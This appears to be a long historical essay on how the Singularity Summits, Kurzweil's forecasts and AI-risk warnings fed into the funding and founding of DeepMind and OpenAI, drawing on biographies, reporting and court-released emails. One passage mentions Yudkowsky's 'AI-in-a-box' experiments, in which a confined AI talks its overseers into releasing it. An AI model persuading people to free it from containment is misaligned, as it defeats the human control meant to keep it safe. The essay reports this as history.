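| October 2011 | New York | David Ferrucci of IBM, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, economist Tyler Cowen |
| October 2012 | San Francisco | Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell |

Kurzweil spoke at all seven summits, Yudkowsky at five and Thiel at four. The speakers also included people who doubted the singularity or disliked the prospect, such as Horgan, a well-known sceptic, and McKibben, who had written a book against re-engineering human beings.

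The institute's staff did not all give the same message. At the 2009 summit, Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks, and his colleague Anna Salamon spoke about shaping the intelligence explosion. Goertzel, still director of research, spoke about routes to beneficial AGI, including virtual pets and robot children. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's finances, lists the titles of these talks.

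The 2010 programme gives an idea of how much of a summit was warning. Here are its 19 speakers, sorted by what they were known for:

| Field | Speakers |
| --- | --- |
| Building general intelligence | Ben Goertzel, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg |
| Reducing the risk from AI | Michael Vassar, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Forecasting and human enhancement | Ray Kurzweil, Ramez Naam, Gregory Stock |
| Robots, touch interfaces and wearable computers | David Hanson, Steve Mann, Mandayam Srinivasan |
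| Medicine and cell biology | Lance Becker, Dennis Bray, Ellen Heber-Katz, Brian Litt |
| Brains, minds and animal cognition | Irene Pepperberg, Terry Sejnowski, John Tooby |
| Debunking paranormal claims | James Randi |

Vassar was the institute's president. He and Yudkowsky were the only speakers at the 2010 summit whose job was to reduce the risk from AI, and three others were trying to build AGI. More than half the speakers were scientists, doctors or engineers working on bodies, brains or machines. A speaker's field only roughly indicates what the talk was about, and Legg also worried about the risk. But the audience probably heard much more about promising research than about the danger of AGI.

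People who followed the institute closely did know its purpose. Weeks before the meeting, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described its mission as lowering the risks of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The post's author had learned this from two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Vassar.

Others took the institute for part of Kurzweil's movement. Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan spoke at the summit that year, and if he could make that mistake, many people in the audience could too.

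So "unintentionally" describes Yudkowsky and Vassar fairly well by 2010, but not Goertzel, who openly wanted AGI built, or Kurzweil, who had been telling readers for a decade to look forward to it.

The organisers could also have foreseen the effect without wanting it. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that AGI researchers answered his warnings by saying that if they delayed their work for safety, projects that didn't care about safety would get there first. He admitted that he used to say the same.

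The institute still had reasons to invite these researchers. It had wanted to persuade other AI projects since 2001, which required talking to them. It also hoped to recruit its own team, and in 2003 Yudkowsky had already told his mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". Anyone bright enough to build a friendly AI was also worth hiring for a laboratory less worried about AI's dangers.

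### What Thiel gave

The records of Thiel's donations come from different places and do not add up to a full history:

| Period | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Up to $100,000, matching other donors | Timelines |
| 2007 | $125,000 | Tax filings, as read in *SIAI—An Examination* |
| The year to February 2011 | $250,000 | The institute's staff, in a rough estimate to Karnofsky |
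| All years | $1,627,000 | MIRI's *Top Contributors* |

The three dated items add up to at most $475,000, less than a third of the total. According to Timelines, Thiel and his foundation funded the institute until 2015, so much of the rest probably came after the summits ended. The total may also overstate what he paid. MIRI, as the institute is now called, includes the matching funds a gift brought in when it adds up recent donors' contributions, and it may have done the same for past donors.

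These sums were small for Thiel but large for the institute. It spent about $500,000 a year in 2011 and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, so Thiel supplied between a third and a half of its income. *SIAI—An Examination* expresses surprise at how much the institute relied on a few large donors rather than the many small ones expected.

It's less clear that Kurzweil's dates persuaded Thiel to donate. He was backing several unlikely causes at once. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million for anti-ageing research, and by 2011 he had reportedly given $1.25 million to the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build self-governing communities at sea. With those interests, he might have supported the Singularity Institute without any particular year in mind. He did say at the 2011 summit that he thought a singularity was important and desirable. The institute's staff would have agreed only if the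 AI was friendly.

### Kurzweil's own school

Kurzweil announced Singularity University in a 2009 TED talk. He founded it with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions, who had spoken at the 2008 summit. It was not an accredited university. It began with a ten-week summer programme on using fast-improving technologies to solve large problems, and added five-day courses for executives. Google, Nokia and Autodesk gave it money.

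Singularity University shared the optimism of Kurzweil's books, and it had a network of business people and far better funding than the Singularity Institute. The start-ups that came out of it included a drone delivery company, a car-sharing service and a business that recovered metals from electronic waste, but none of these is an AGI laboratory. A few examples can't settle the matter, but they suggest that spreading Kurzweil's outlook among people with money was not enough to produce a laboratory like DeepMind, which also took someone who already wanted to build AGI and had some idea how.

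In December 2012 Singularity University bought the summit from the institute, but it did not continue the event in its original form. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, welcomed the sale because he thought the summit was "always off-topic" for the institute. In January 2013 the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by April it had decided to do less outreach and focus on the mathematics of friendly AI.

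### Why a meeting recruits differently from a book

Legg read Kurzweil's book in about 2001, nine years before he had a company. A book can reach many people, but its readers still have to find colleagues and funders. The summit reached fewer people but could help them find both.

The summit was also cheap. Yudkowsky's plan had scheduled conventions for when the institute had about $10 million, but the 2007 summit cost only $101,577. The institute began charging for admission and taking sponsors in 2008, and by 2010 the summit brought in more than it cost. The summit combined the two ways of reaching donors that Yudkowsky had listed in 2000, because an investor who came for the talks could then talk privately with a speaker.

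This mattered most to people with a goal that ordinary investors thought absurd, as Klein had found when he looked for money for Goertzel's research. Investors who spent a weekend at the Singularity Summit probably didn't think it absurd, so a founder could skip the argument that AGI was possible and explain why his team could build it. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors.

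Speaking at the summit also helped Legg. Most AI researchers thought his forecasts were crazy, but there he appeared alongside established neuroscientists and biologists, who did not have to agree with him or the institute. Karnofsky told the institute's staff in 2011 that many impressive people had loose connections with them, such as speaking at the summit, but that few explicitly endorsed their mission. The summit could therefore make AGI look respectable to an investor even if hardly anyone there accepted the warning.

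The organisers could choose the speakers but couldn't control what people agreed to do after meeting. Nobody seems to have kept a record of the projects that began this way. *SIAI—An Examination* includes the guess that people gained at least as much from meeting one another as from the talks, and the hope that they would go on to fund solutions to the risks. Its author had no data on this and had already pledged a donation.

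The institute's staff welcomed at least one such connection. When Karnofsky said in 2011 that few experts seemed to endorse the institute's work, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their most impressive supporters. They added that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of their community and might soon hire another.

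## How did DeepMind get its first investors?

DeepMind's first large investment came from Peter Thiel, and its founders reached him through the Singularity Summit of August 2010. More people invested over the next three years, and then Google bought the company. The investors had different reasons, and few seem to have invested because of a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

The fullest history is *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Demis Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, which Penguin Random House (2026) published in March. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length and spoke to about 100 other AI insiders. He also discussed the funding story with the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) and at a public event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

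Two earlier investigations help check his account. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843, relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources because Hassabis refused to be interviewed. For *Ego, fear and money* (2023), the New York Times reporters Metz, Weise and colleagues spoke to more than 80 people, including Hassabis.

### What Hassabis already wanted

Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he met Legg. He learned chess at four, and by 13 he was the second-best player in the world for his age. Entrepreneur's *How a Love of Chess Led the CEO of Google’s DeepMind* quotes him recalling that when he practised on a chess computer, he was more interested in how someone had programmed it. In his early teens he tried to write AI programs on an Amiga 500, a home computer. While still a teenager he programmed a hit video game, *Theme Park*. According to Mallaby, Hassabis's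 boss then offered him a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to stay, but he turned it down to study computer science at Cambridge.

In his late teens Hassabis also read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems. He told Mallaby that this was when he became convinced he could build AI. Mallaby, who says he got stuck after 150 pages, takes the book's message to be that computers will one day do whatever a human brain can do. That message doesn't include a date. Hassabis committed himself to building AGI without needing a rough forecast of when to expect it, like the one Legg had taken from Kurzweil.

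Most of this is what Hassabis himself recalled after he had succeeded, but other people remember his ambition too. Hodson reports that in the summer of 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. Charles Matthews, who ran Go tournaments at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis "had a plan" and, at 20, thought certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted.

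Matthews thinks Hassabis started his own games studio, Elixir, just to get experience managing people. Hassabis closed it in 2005 and began a PhD in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), which would teach him how the brain works. This account may make his career look more planned than it was. Mallaby says Elixir failed because Hassabis demanded more of his engineers than they could deliver, which suggests he wasn't running it only for the experience.

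Hassabis usually explains his work on AI by talking about science. In *Demis Hassabis* (2024), an interview for the Nobel Prize, he said he had always thought AI could be "the ultimate tool to help scientists". He told Mallaby that understanding nature would bring him closer to what he would call God. He also identifies with the hero of *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who saves humanity from aliens, but he had already wanted to build AI for more than ten years when he read it at about 30. None of these reasons depends on AGI arriving by a particular year.

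Mallaby writes in his biography that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post). But Hassabis did share the belief that AI would be safest if a single project built it, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, as the Manhattan Project had done. Another review of the biography, *Book Review* on the Substack blog Millicosm, argues that Hassabis never behaved as if he thought the singularity was near. If he had, it argues, he would have put more effort into AI that writes code and less into quantum chemistry. He made those choices much later, so they are weak evidence of what he believed in 2010.

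### Why he teamed up with Legg

Hodson says only that Hassabis and Legg met at UCL, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. Mallaby credits a talk Legg gave in 2009 with bringing them together, and says it "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In the talk, Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He argued that stronger algorithms, more powerful computers and growing amounts of online data were leading to an intelligence explosion.

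The mention of data matters because Legg's long blog post of December 2009 left it out. If Mallaby describes the talk accurately, Legg was already using growth in data in his argument that year, which somewhat supports his later account of why he had believed Kurzweil.

Towards the end of the talk, Legg said that such machines could threaten people and might be impossible to control. Mallaby noticed in the video that he was smiling as he said it. When someone in the audience asked how to prevent this, Legg repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is absurd.

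The talk is the best evidence that a forecast influenced Hassabis. But Mallaby didn't tell Ferriss how the talk led to the company, and Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was about 17. The talk seems more likely to have shown him someone who shared his goal and had thought hard about when they could reach it. He also needed a partner. According to Millicosm's review, he turned to Legg because his old colleague David Silver was still worn out from Elixir.

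The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had been Hassabis's friend since their school days. According to Millicosm's review, he never believed in superintelligence and was more interested in practical problems, such as giving nurses better pagers. Legg is therefore the only one of the three founders for whom there is clear evidence that a forecast changed his career.

### Finding Thiel

Few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010. According to a passage from Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out, David Gammon, an eccentric financier, was the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor. Gammon told Mallaby that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and that building it meant finding "God's algorithm". This was an unusual reason to invest, and it was not based on extrapolating computing power.

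Hassabis had heard that California had real venture capitalists, so he went there. According to Hodson, he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, and his lecture there was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel, who funded the event. Hodson's sources for this were probably anonymous, but Hassabis later confirmed part of it, telling Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year.

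In his talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", Hassabis proposed studying the general methods by which a brain processes information. Recent experiments suggested, for example, that it learns by replaying experiences during sleep. His approach fell between two others. One group of researchers had tried to write down all the rules of human thought, but Hassabis said the brain was too subtle for that. Another group was trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying the transistors in a computer to find out how Microsoft Excel works. Hodson mentions no date for AGI in his description of the talk. The opening slide carried the DeepMind logo, the first public reference to the company.

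Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. According to Millicosm's review, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. Legg already knew the people around the Singularity Institute and had argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on his 2008 essay. Kurzweil's forecast had drawn Legg into AGI, and so led indirectly to Hassabis's introduction to Thiel.

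None of these accounts explains why Yudkowsky made the introduction even though he already thought AGI would be dangerous by default. He may have thought these founders were safer than others. Metz and colleagues say all three believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world.

In the New York Times version, Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco and saw a chessboard in the living room. He knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to use it to start a conversation. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that he told Thiel the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths, and that the best players understand the tension between them. Mallaby puts this conversation at the summit. Either way, Hassabis did not mention his company. Thiel invited him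 back the next day, and he returned with Legg and Suleyman to pitch it.

There is therefore good evidence that the introduction depended on the summit and the people around it, but it's much less clear that a forecast helped persuade Thiel.

### Why Thiel said yes

Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest during their first meeting. If so, Thiel probably already took the idea of AGI seriously when he met the founders. He had been donating to the Singularity Institute since 2006 and had spoken at its summits.

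Hodson reports that at the 2009 summit, a year before meeting Hassabis, Thiel said his biggest fear for the future was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, and that he was less worried about a robot uprising. He thought the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

This is the best evidence of how singularity ideas influenced Thiel. He seems to have accepted that a singularity was possible and would be good, but worried that it wouldn't come soon enough by itself. He saw funding an AGI company as a way to bring it forward. Someone who was sure that AGI was coming in 2029 might also have invested, to own part of the company that built it, but would have had no reason to worry that it would be late.

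Thiel also had business reasons to invest. He told Mallaby that people tend to have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was one to build AGI. Mallaby explains that venture capitalists look for founders with a mission because such people don't give up. The LessWrong review adds that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. Most people in 2010 thought AI start-ups were hopeless, and Thiel made a point of backing unpopular ideas.

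The usual figure for the first investment is $2.25 million, but accounts of it vary:

| Account | What Thiel's side paid | Other details of the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metz and colleagues | £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) | Thiel and his venture capital firm paid it together |
| Hodson | £1.4 million | The company raised £2 million in all |
| Mallaby, speaking to Ferriss | $2 million | The company was valued at $4 million, so this bought half of it |

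The first two match, and $2.25 million is the £1.4 million converted to dollars. Other investors would then have supplied £600,000, or nearly $1 million. Mallaby was speaking from memory and may have rounded, or he may have been remembering the whole round in pounds, since £2 million at a valuation of £4 million would also buy half the company. In that case Thiel's side would have got about 35%.

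Mallaby says Hassabis accepted these terms because he had no plan B. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. That was his own judgement, and Gammon's interest suggests that at least one other person was willing to consider it. DeepMind officially came into existence on 15 November 2010, three months after the summit.

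### Luke Nosek's enthusiasm

Luke Nosek pushed hardest for the investment. He had worked with Thiel in the early days of PayPal and was one of the first partners at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Nosek had backed Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which became a huge success for Founders Fund. Mallaby told Ferriss that by 2010 Nosek was looking for the next Musk, and that he fell "in love with Demis".

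Founders Fund nearly turned DeepMind down because of its location. Hassabis refused to leave London, and Thiel had never invested outside the United States. Nosek promised to fly to London for board meetings, and according to Mallaby, he persuaded the firm to invest.

Founders Fund did not put investments to a vote, which helped DeepMind because the doubters could have used a vote to stop the investment. Thiel thought that voting would leave the firm with middling companies that nobody objected to, when most of the profit in venture capital comes from a few unlikely successes. He let partners follow their own convictions instead.

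In Mallaby's account, Nosek's reasons were about Hassabis, who was charming and brilliant and had wanted to do this since he was a teenager. Nothing in the account suggests that a forecast persuaded Nosek, or that he and Hassabis needed the summit to meet once Hassabis knew Thiel.

### Elon Musk and a warning

About two years after the first investment, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Founders Fund. He visited SpaceX, where the two had lunch. In *The control key* (2023), Hassabis recalls Musk explaining that he wanted to send people to Mars because a colony there might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

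In a fuller account by Metz and colleagues, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. Musk was speechless because he hadn't thought of this danger. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the people creating the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run.

Among DeepMind's investors, Musk is the clearest case of someone persuaded by an argument about superintelligence. He heard that AI could wipe out humanity, with no forecast of when, and responded by investing in DeepMind. The singularity summits played no direct part in his decision, though he and Hassabis met only because Thiel's firm had invested in both their companies.

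Mallaby describes Musk's motives less kindly. He thinks Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the twenty-first century and was unwilling to leave something as important as AI to others. In his version, Musk fell silent for a long time and then said he wanted to do AI too. The two explanations may both be right, since Musk could have wanted to be near a danger in order to control it and also wanted to win. In both, Musk's interest follows from Hassabis telling him how powerful AI would be.

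### Jaan Tallinn's 1%

Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, has clarified that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although people sometimes name him alongside Thiel as an original backer. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute and spoke at the 2011 summit, so he knew its warnings about AI well. In his correction, he doesn't say whether those warnings were why he invested, or how he met DeepMind's founders. He and the founders belonged to the same small circle, so either the warnings or an introduction could have played a part. His stake of about 1% could have given him some access to the company but not much control.

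### Why Thiel stopped

As each round got larger, the early investors had to decide how much to put in. In the second and third rounds, the other partners at Founders Fund started asking Hassabis what his product would be. The question exasperated him, and he told Mallaby that AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, and that anyone who asked about "the widget" hadn't understood AGI.

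Nosek attended DeepMind's board meetings and came back, as Mallaby puts it, buzzing with excitement, but his partners stayed in California and remained sceptical. He repeatedly assured Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the next round. At the last minute, the firm declined to lead the third round, though it contributed some money.

The LessWrong review, citing Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. This is probably the same episode, though the accounts differ somewhat on whether the firm stopped investing completely. The reviewer understands the objection to the price but finds it bizarre that anyone could call AI too mainstream in 2012.

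It looks less bizarre given what happened that autumn. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy, then auctioned themselves to technology companies. Metz and colleagues say that DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft left at around $37 million, and Google won at $44 million, with Baidu still bidding. AI was far from mainstream with the public, but a venture capitalist could see large companies competing for the researchers DeepMind needed.

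Although Thiel believed in the singularity and wanted it sooner, that can't have been his only reason for investing, because he stopped when the evidence for fast progress improved. If he had invested because he was confident that AGI was coming within twenty years, the success of neural networks should have made him keener, unless the price had risen even faster than his confidence. Instead, he lost interest once other people agreed, as a contrarian investor would.

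### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the auction of Hinton's group changed his mind because he saw that rich companies were determined to buy the best researchers.

Mallaby's reviewers add that Hassabis disliked raising money. According to Millicosm's review, he was spending half his time in California trying to sell investors on the company. Hodson disagrees about how badly DeepMind needed cash, writing that it had plenty and had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. DeepMind could have had enough to continue at its current size but not enough to compete with Google for researchers and computers.

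By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Musk had unintentionally helped cause this. He owned only a small stake, but both reviews say he boasted about it to Larry Page, a Google co-founder and its chief executive at the time, which brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Page also saw DeepMind's system teach itself to play Atari video games and decided he wanted the company.

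Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Mallaby says Hassabis turned him down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. The LessWrong review agrees that computing power was the main consideration and that Google's promise to supply enough was credible.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders more money than Google did. Hassabis had dinner with him, partly to hurry Google along, and tested how much he cared about AI. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, but he was just as enthusiastic when Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than the other technologies.

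Metz and colleagues give another reason why the founders refused Facebook. The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it produced. Google accepted both conditions, but Zuckerberg did not. Hodson reports that DeepMind and Google signed a contract in the year before the sale that gave such a board control of any AGI.

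Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company, so he did not need a summit to interest him in AI. His vision of the future did resemble Kurzweil's. Metz and colleagues describe him arguing with Musk in 2015 that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines. The accounts of the purchase trace his interest to his father's work, Musk's boasting and the Atari demonstration, though it is reasonable to guess that he had also read Kurzweil.

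Google completed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Mallaby puts the price at £400 million ($658 million), Metz and colleagues at $650 million, and Hodson at $600 million. Tallinn's stake of about 1% would have been worth roughly $6.5 million.

Hodson says Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return. That would have turned the $2.25 million from Thiel's side into about $115 million, or just under a fifth of the company at any of these prices. Thiel's side had started with between a third and a half, so later investors had diluted its share considerably.

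## Did forecasts and warnings also bring people to OpenAI, Anthropic and other projects?

Legg went into AI because a forecast persuaded him that AGI was within reach. Warnings can also draw people in, because someone who believes AGI is dangerous and unstoppable may decide that the safest course is to build it before somebody careless does. OpenAI's founders reasoned largely this way, and the rival they feared was Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before OpenAI started. Anthropic's founders had both a warning and a forecast, but their forecast came more from their own experiments than from Kurzweil.

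The evidence for these motives is uneven. Emails and essays from 2015 show what the founders said before anyone knew how their companies would turn out, but the founders often wrote them to persuade someone. By the time they gave later interviews and court testimony, they had companies to promote or a lawsuit to win. Other claims about their motives come only from outsiders.

### What Altman wrote before OpenAI

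In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests in very young start-ups, published two essays on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman thought a machine could wipe people out without malice, because most goals are easier to reach with resources that people are using. He compared this to people killing bacteria when they wash their hands.

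Altman recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bostrom had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Altman published his praise about three months before he proposed a laboratory, which is good evidence that the book mattered to him but doesn't show that it changed his mind. He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

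Altman's warning did not depend on a date. He found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether machines would surpass people in ten years or a hundred. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called this "probably still decades away" and gave no year. In a footnote, he suggested that readers who wanted to guess the date assume that a brain has 100 trillion connections and that each neuron fires about five times a second, then work out when a computer could simulate that. These numbers give 500 trillion signals a second, five times Moravec's estimate and a fortieth of Kurzweil's. He evidently thought the method behind singularity forecasts was reasonable, but he wasn't relying on it.

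Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second essay to the first week of March. In it, Altman asked governments to regulate. He wanted companies to show regulators their systems' abilities periodically and a person to approve each step when software improved itself. He also wanted regulation to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because he thought a great deal depended on the first superhuman machine. Readers who agreed could support a regulator or try to make sure that "the good guys" built that machine.

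### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

A month later, in June, Altman proposed a mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He also had a letter calling for regulation. In March regulation had been his answer to the danger, but he now suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing the letter, and Musk agreed.

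Fear of a rival can make a project urgent without any timeline. Legg needed a rough date to plan a career around. Altman thought AGI was probably decades away, which alone is no reason to start a laboratory this year. But if Google is already working on AGI with far more money, waiting looks dangerous whether it is ten years away or forty.

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the laboratory's founding mission as a nonprofit, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. Readers can find them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints some of them and names the case they come from. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection to rebut Musk. When the case came to trial in 2026, Musk testified about why OpenAI exists, as Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder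 of loving robots as much as people*, reported. The founders have explained its existence in several ways:

| Date | Who | Reason given | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 | Altman | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first | Email proposing the project |
| April 2016 | Musk | AI could do great harm, so no one company or person should control it | Email four months after the launch |
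| September 2017 | Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever | To make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship" | Email during a quarrel over control |
| February 2023 | Altman | Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" | Public post |
| April 2026 | Musk | Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring people over digital life | Court testimony |

According to all three emails, the founders feared one company or person controlling AI, and none of the emails gives a date for AGI as a reason. Musk's testimony about Page fits the emails, since he took Page's remark as a sign that the head of Google was not taking the risks seriously. But he testified eleven years later, in a case where he would benefit if jurors believed OpenAI had begun as a charity. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so jurors did not have to decide whose history was right.

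Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told Bloomberg people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. If he has the year right, he wanted to build AGI before he wrote to Musk that nobody could stop it, and that email might have been partly a pitch to a rich man who already feared AI. The two accounts can both be true, but they leave it unclear how much of Altman's decision came from the warning and how much from an ambition he already had.

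People who accept the warning also need to believe that they can compete. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). When Brockman, who was organising the new laboratory, drafted its announcement in November 2015, Musk, too, worried that a $100 million budget would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

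### DeepMind as the threat

Musk had worried about superintelligence since his lunch with Hassabis, and by 2016 he saw DeepMind as the danger. That February he told his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He wrote that it might not pass 50% within two or three years, but would probably pass 10%.

This is a short timeline. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing and several problems, including language, were unsolved. Musk was still worried three days later, when he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was arguing for higher salaries at the time, which gave him a reason to play up the threat.

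Musk's phrase was an unfriendly description of the single AGI project that Hassabis had in mind as a safety measure.

The singularity forecasts therefore reached OpenAI indirectly. Kurzweil's book had influenced DeepMind's founding through Legg, and fear of DeepMind made Musk willing to fund a competitor, which did not require anyone to believe Kurzweil's dates. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million, according to Roytburg.

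### What Altman credited to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman wrote this more than seven years after the event, when Yudkowsky was publicly accusing companies like Altman's of endangering everyone. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the post, read it as retaliation. Telling someone who dreads AGI that he did more than anyone to hasten it is an effective insult, whether or not it is true. Even so, people often quote the post as a confession from someone who would know, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* cites it as evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

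Independent reporting of Hassabis's introduction to Thiel supports the claim about DeepMind, but there is less evidence about OpenAI. The released 2015 emails between OpenAI's founders don't mention Yudkowsky, though they include only those relevant to a lawsuit.

Altman's second essay is a better sign of Yudkowsky's influence. It refers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", which Yudkowsky had made famous by playing a confined AI and talking people into releasing him. Altman also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Karnofsky of GiveWell for reading drafts.

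Altman knew Yudkowsky's ideas, and knew people close to him, before he proposed OpenAI, so Yudkowsky likely had some influence. Only Altman's later statement supports the stronger claim that this influence was "critical", which implies that OpenAI would not exist without Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky had already heard and rejected AGI researchers' argument that they had to beat careless rivals. OpenAI's founders accepted his premise that the first AGI would matter enormously, but disagreed with him about what to do about it.

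### A mission that attracted researchers

OpenAI's founders used the warning both to justify the project and to hire people. When Musk edited the December 2015 launch announcement, he wrote that its whole point was to attract talented researchers. The draft admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers and said the founders hoped the goal would matter more. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of the founders' private motives, but good evidence of what they thought would appeal to researchers.

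OpenAI's pitch seems to have worked on some recruits. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had signed up. He told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Sutskever, one of the two students Google had acquired along with Hinton, later testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, ABC7 News reported.

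Money mattered too. The founding team had accepted annual salaries of $175,000. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers. Employees could also get a stake in YC's start-ups. Sutskever now estimates that his share of OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, but he could hardly have expected that when he joined a nonprofit.

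Other people who took the danger seriously thought OpenAI was making it worse. Days after the launch, the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared OpenAI's plan to share AI widely with sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments.

Sutskever answered that everyone should share the benefits of AI, but that OpenAI could stop publishing its science as it got closer to AGI. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed.

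### A forecast that helped raise money

Forecasts mattered more once OpenAI needed money. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a case for AGI that resembled Kurzweil's but also gave a reason to expect that the missing software would be developed.

He argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep it all in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what researchers can discover. He wrote that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern computers. He thought several key ideas were still missing, but that researchers with enough hardware would find them.

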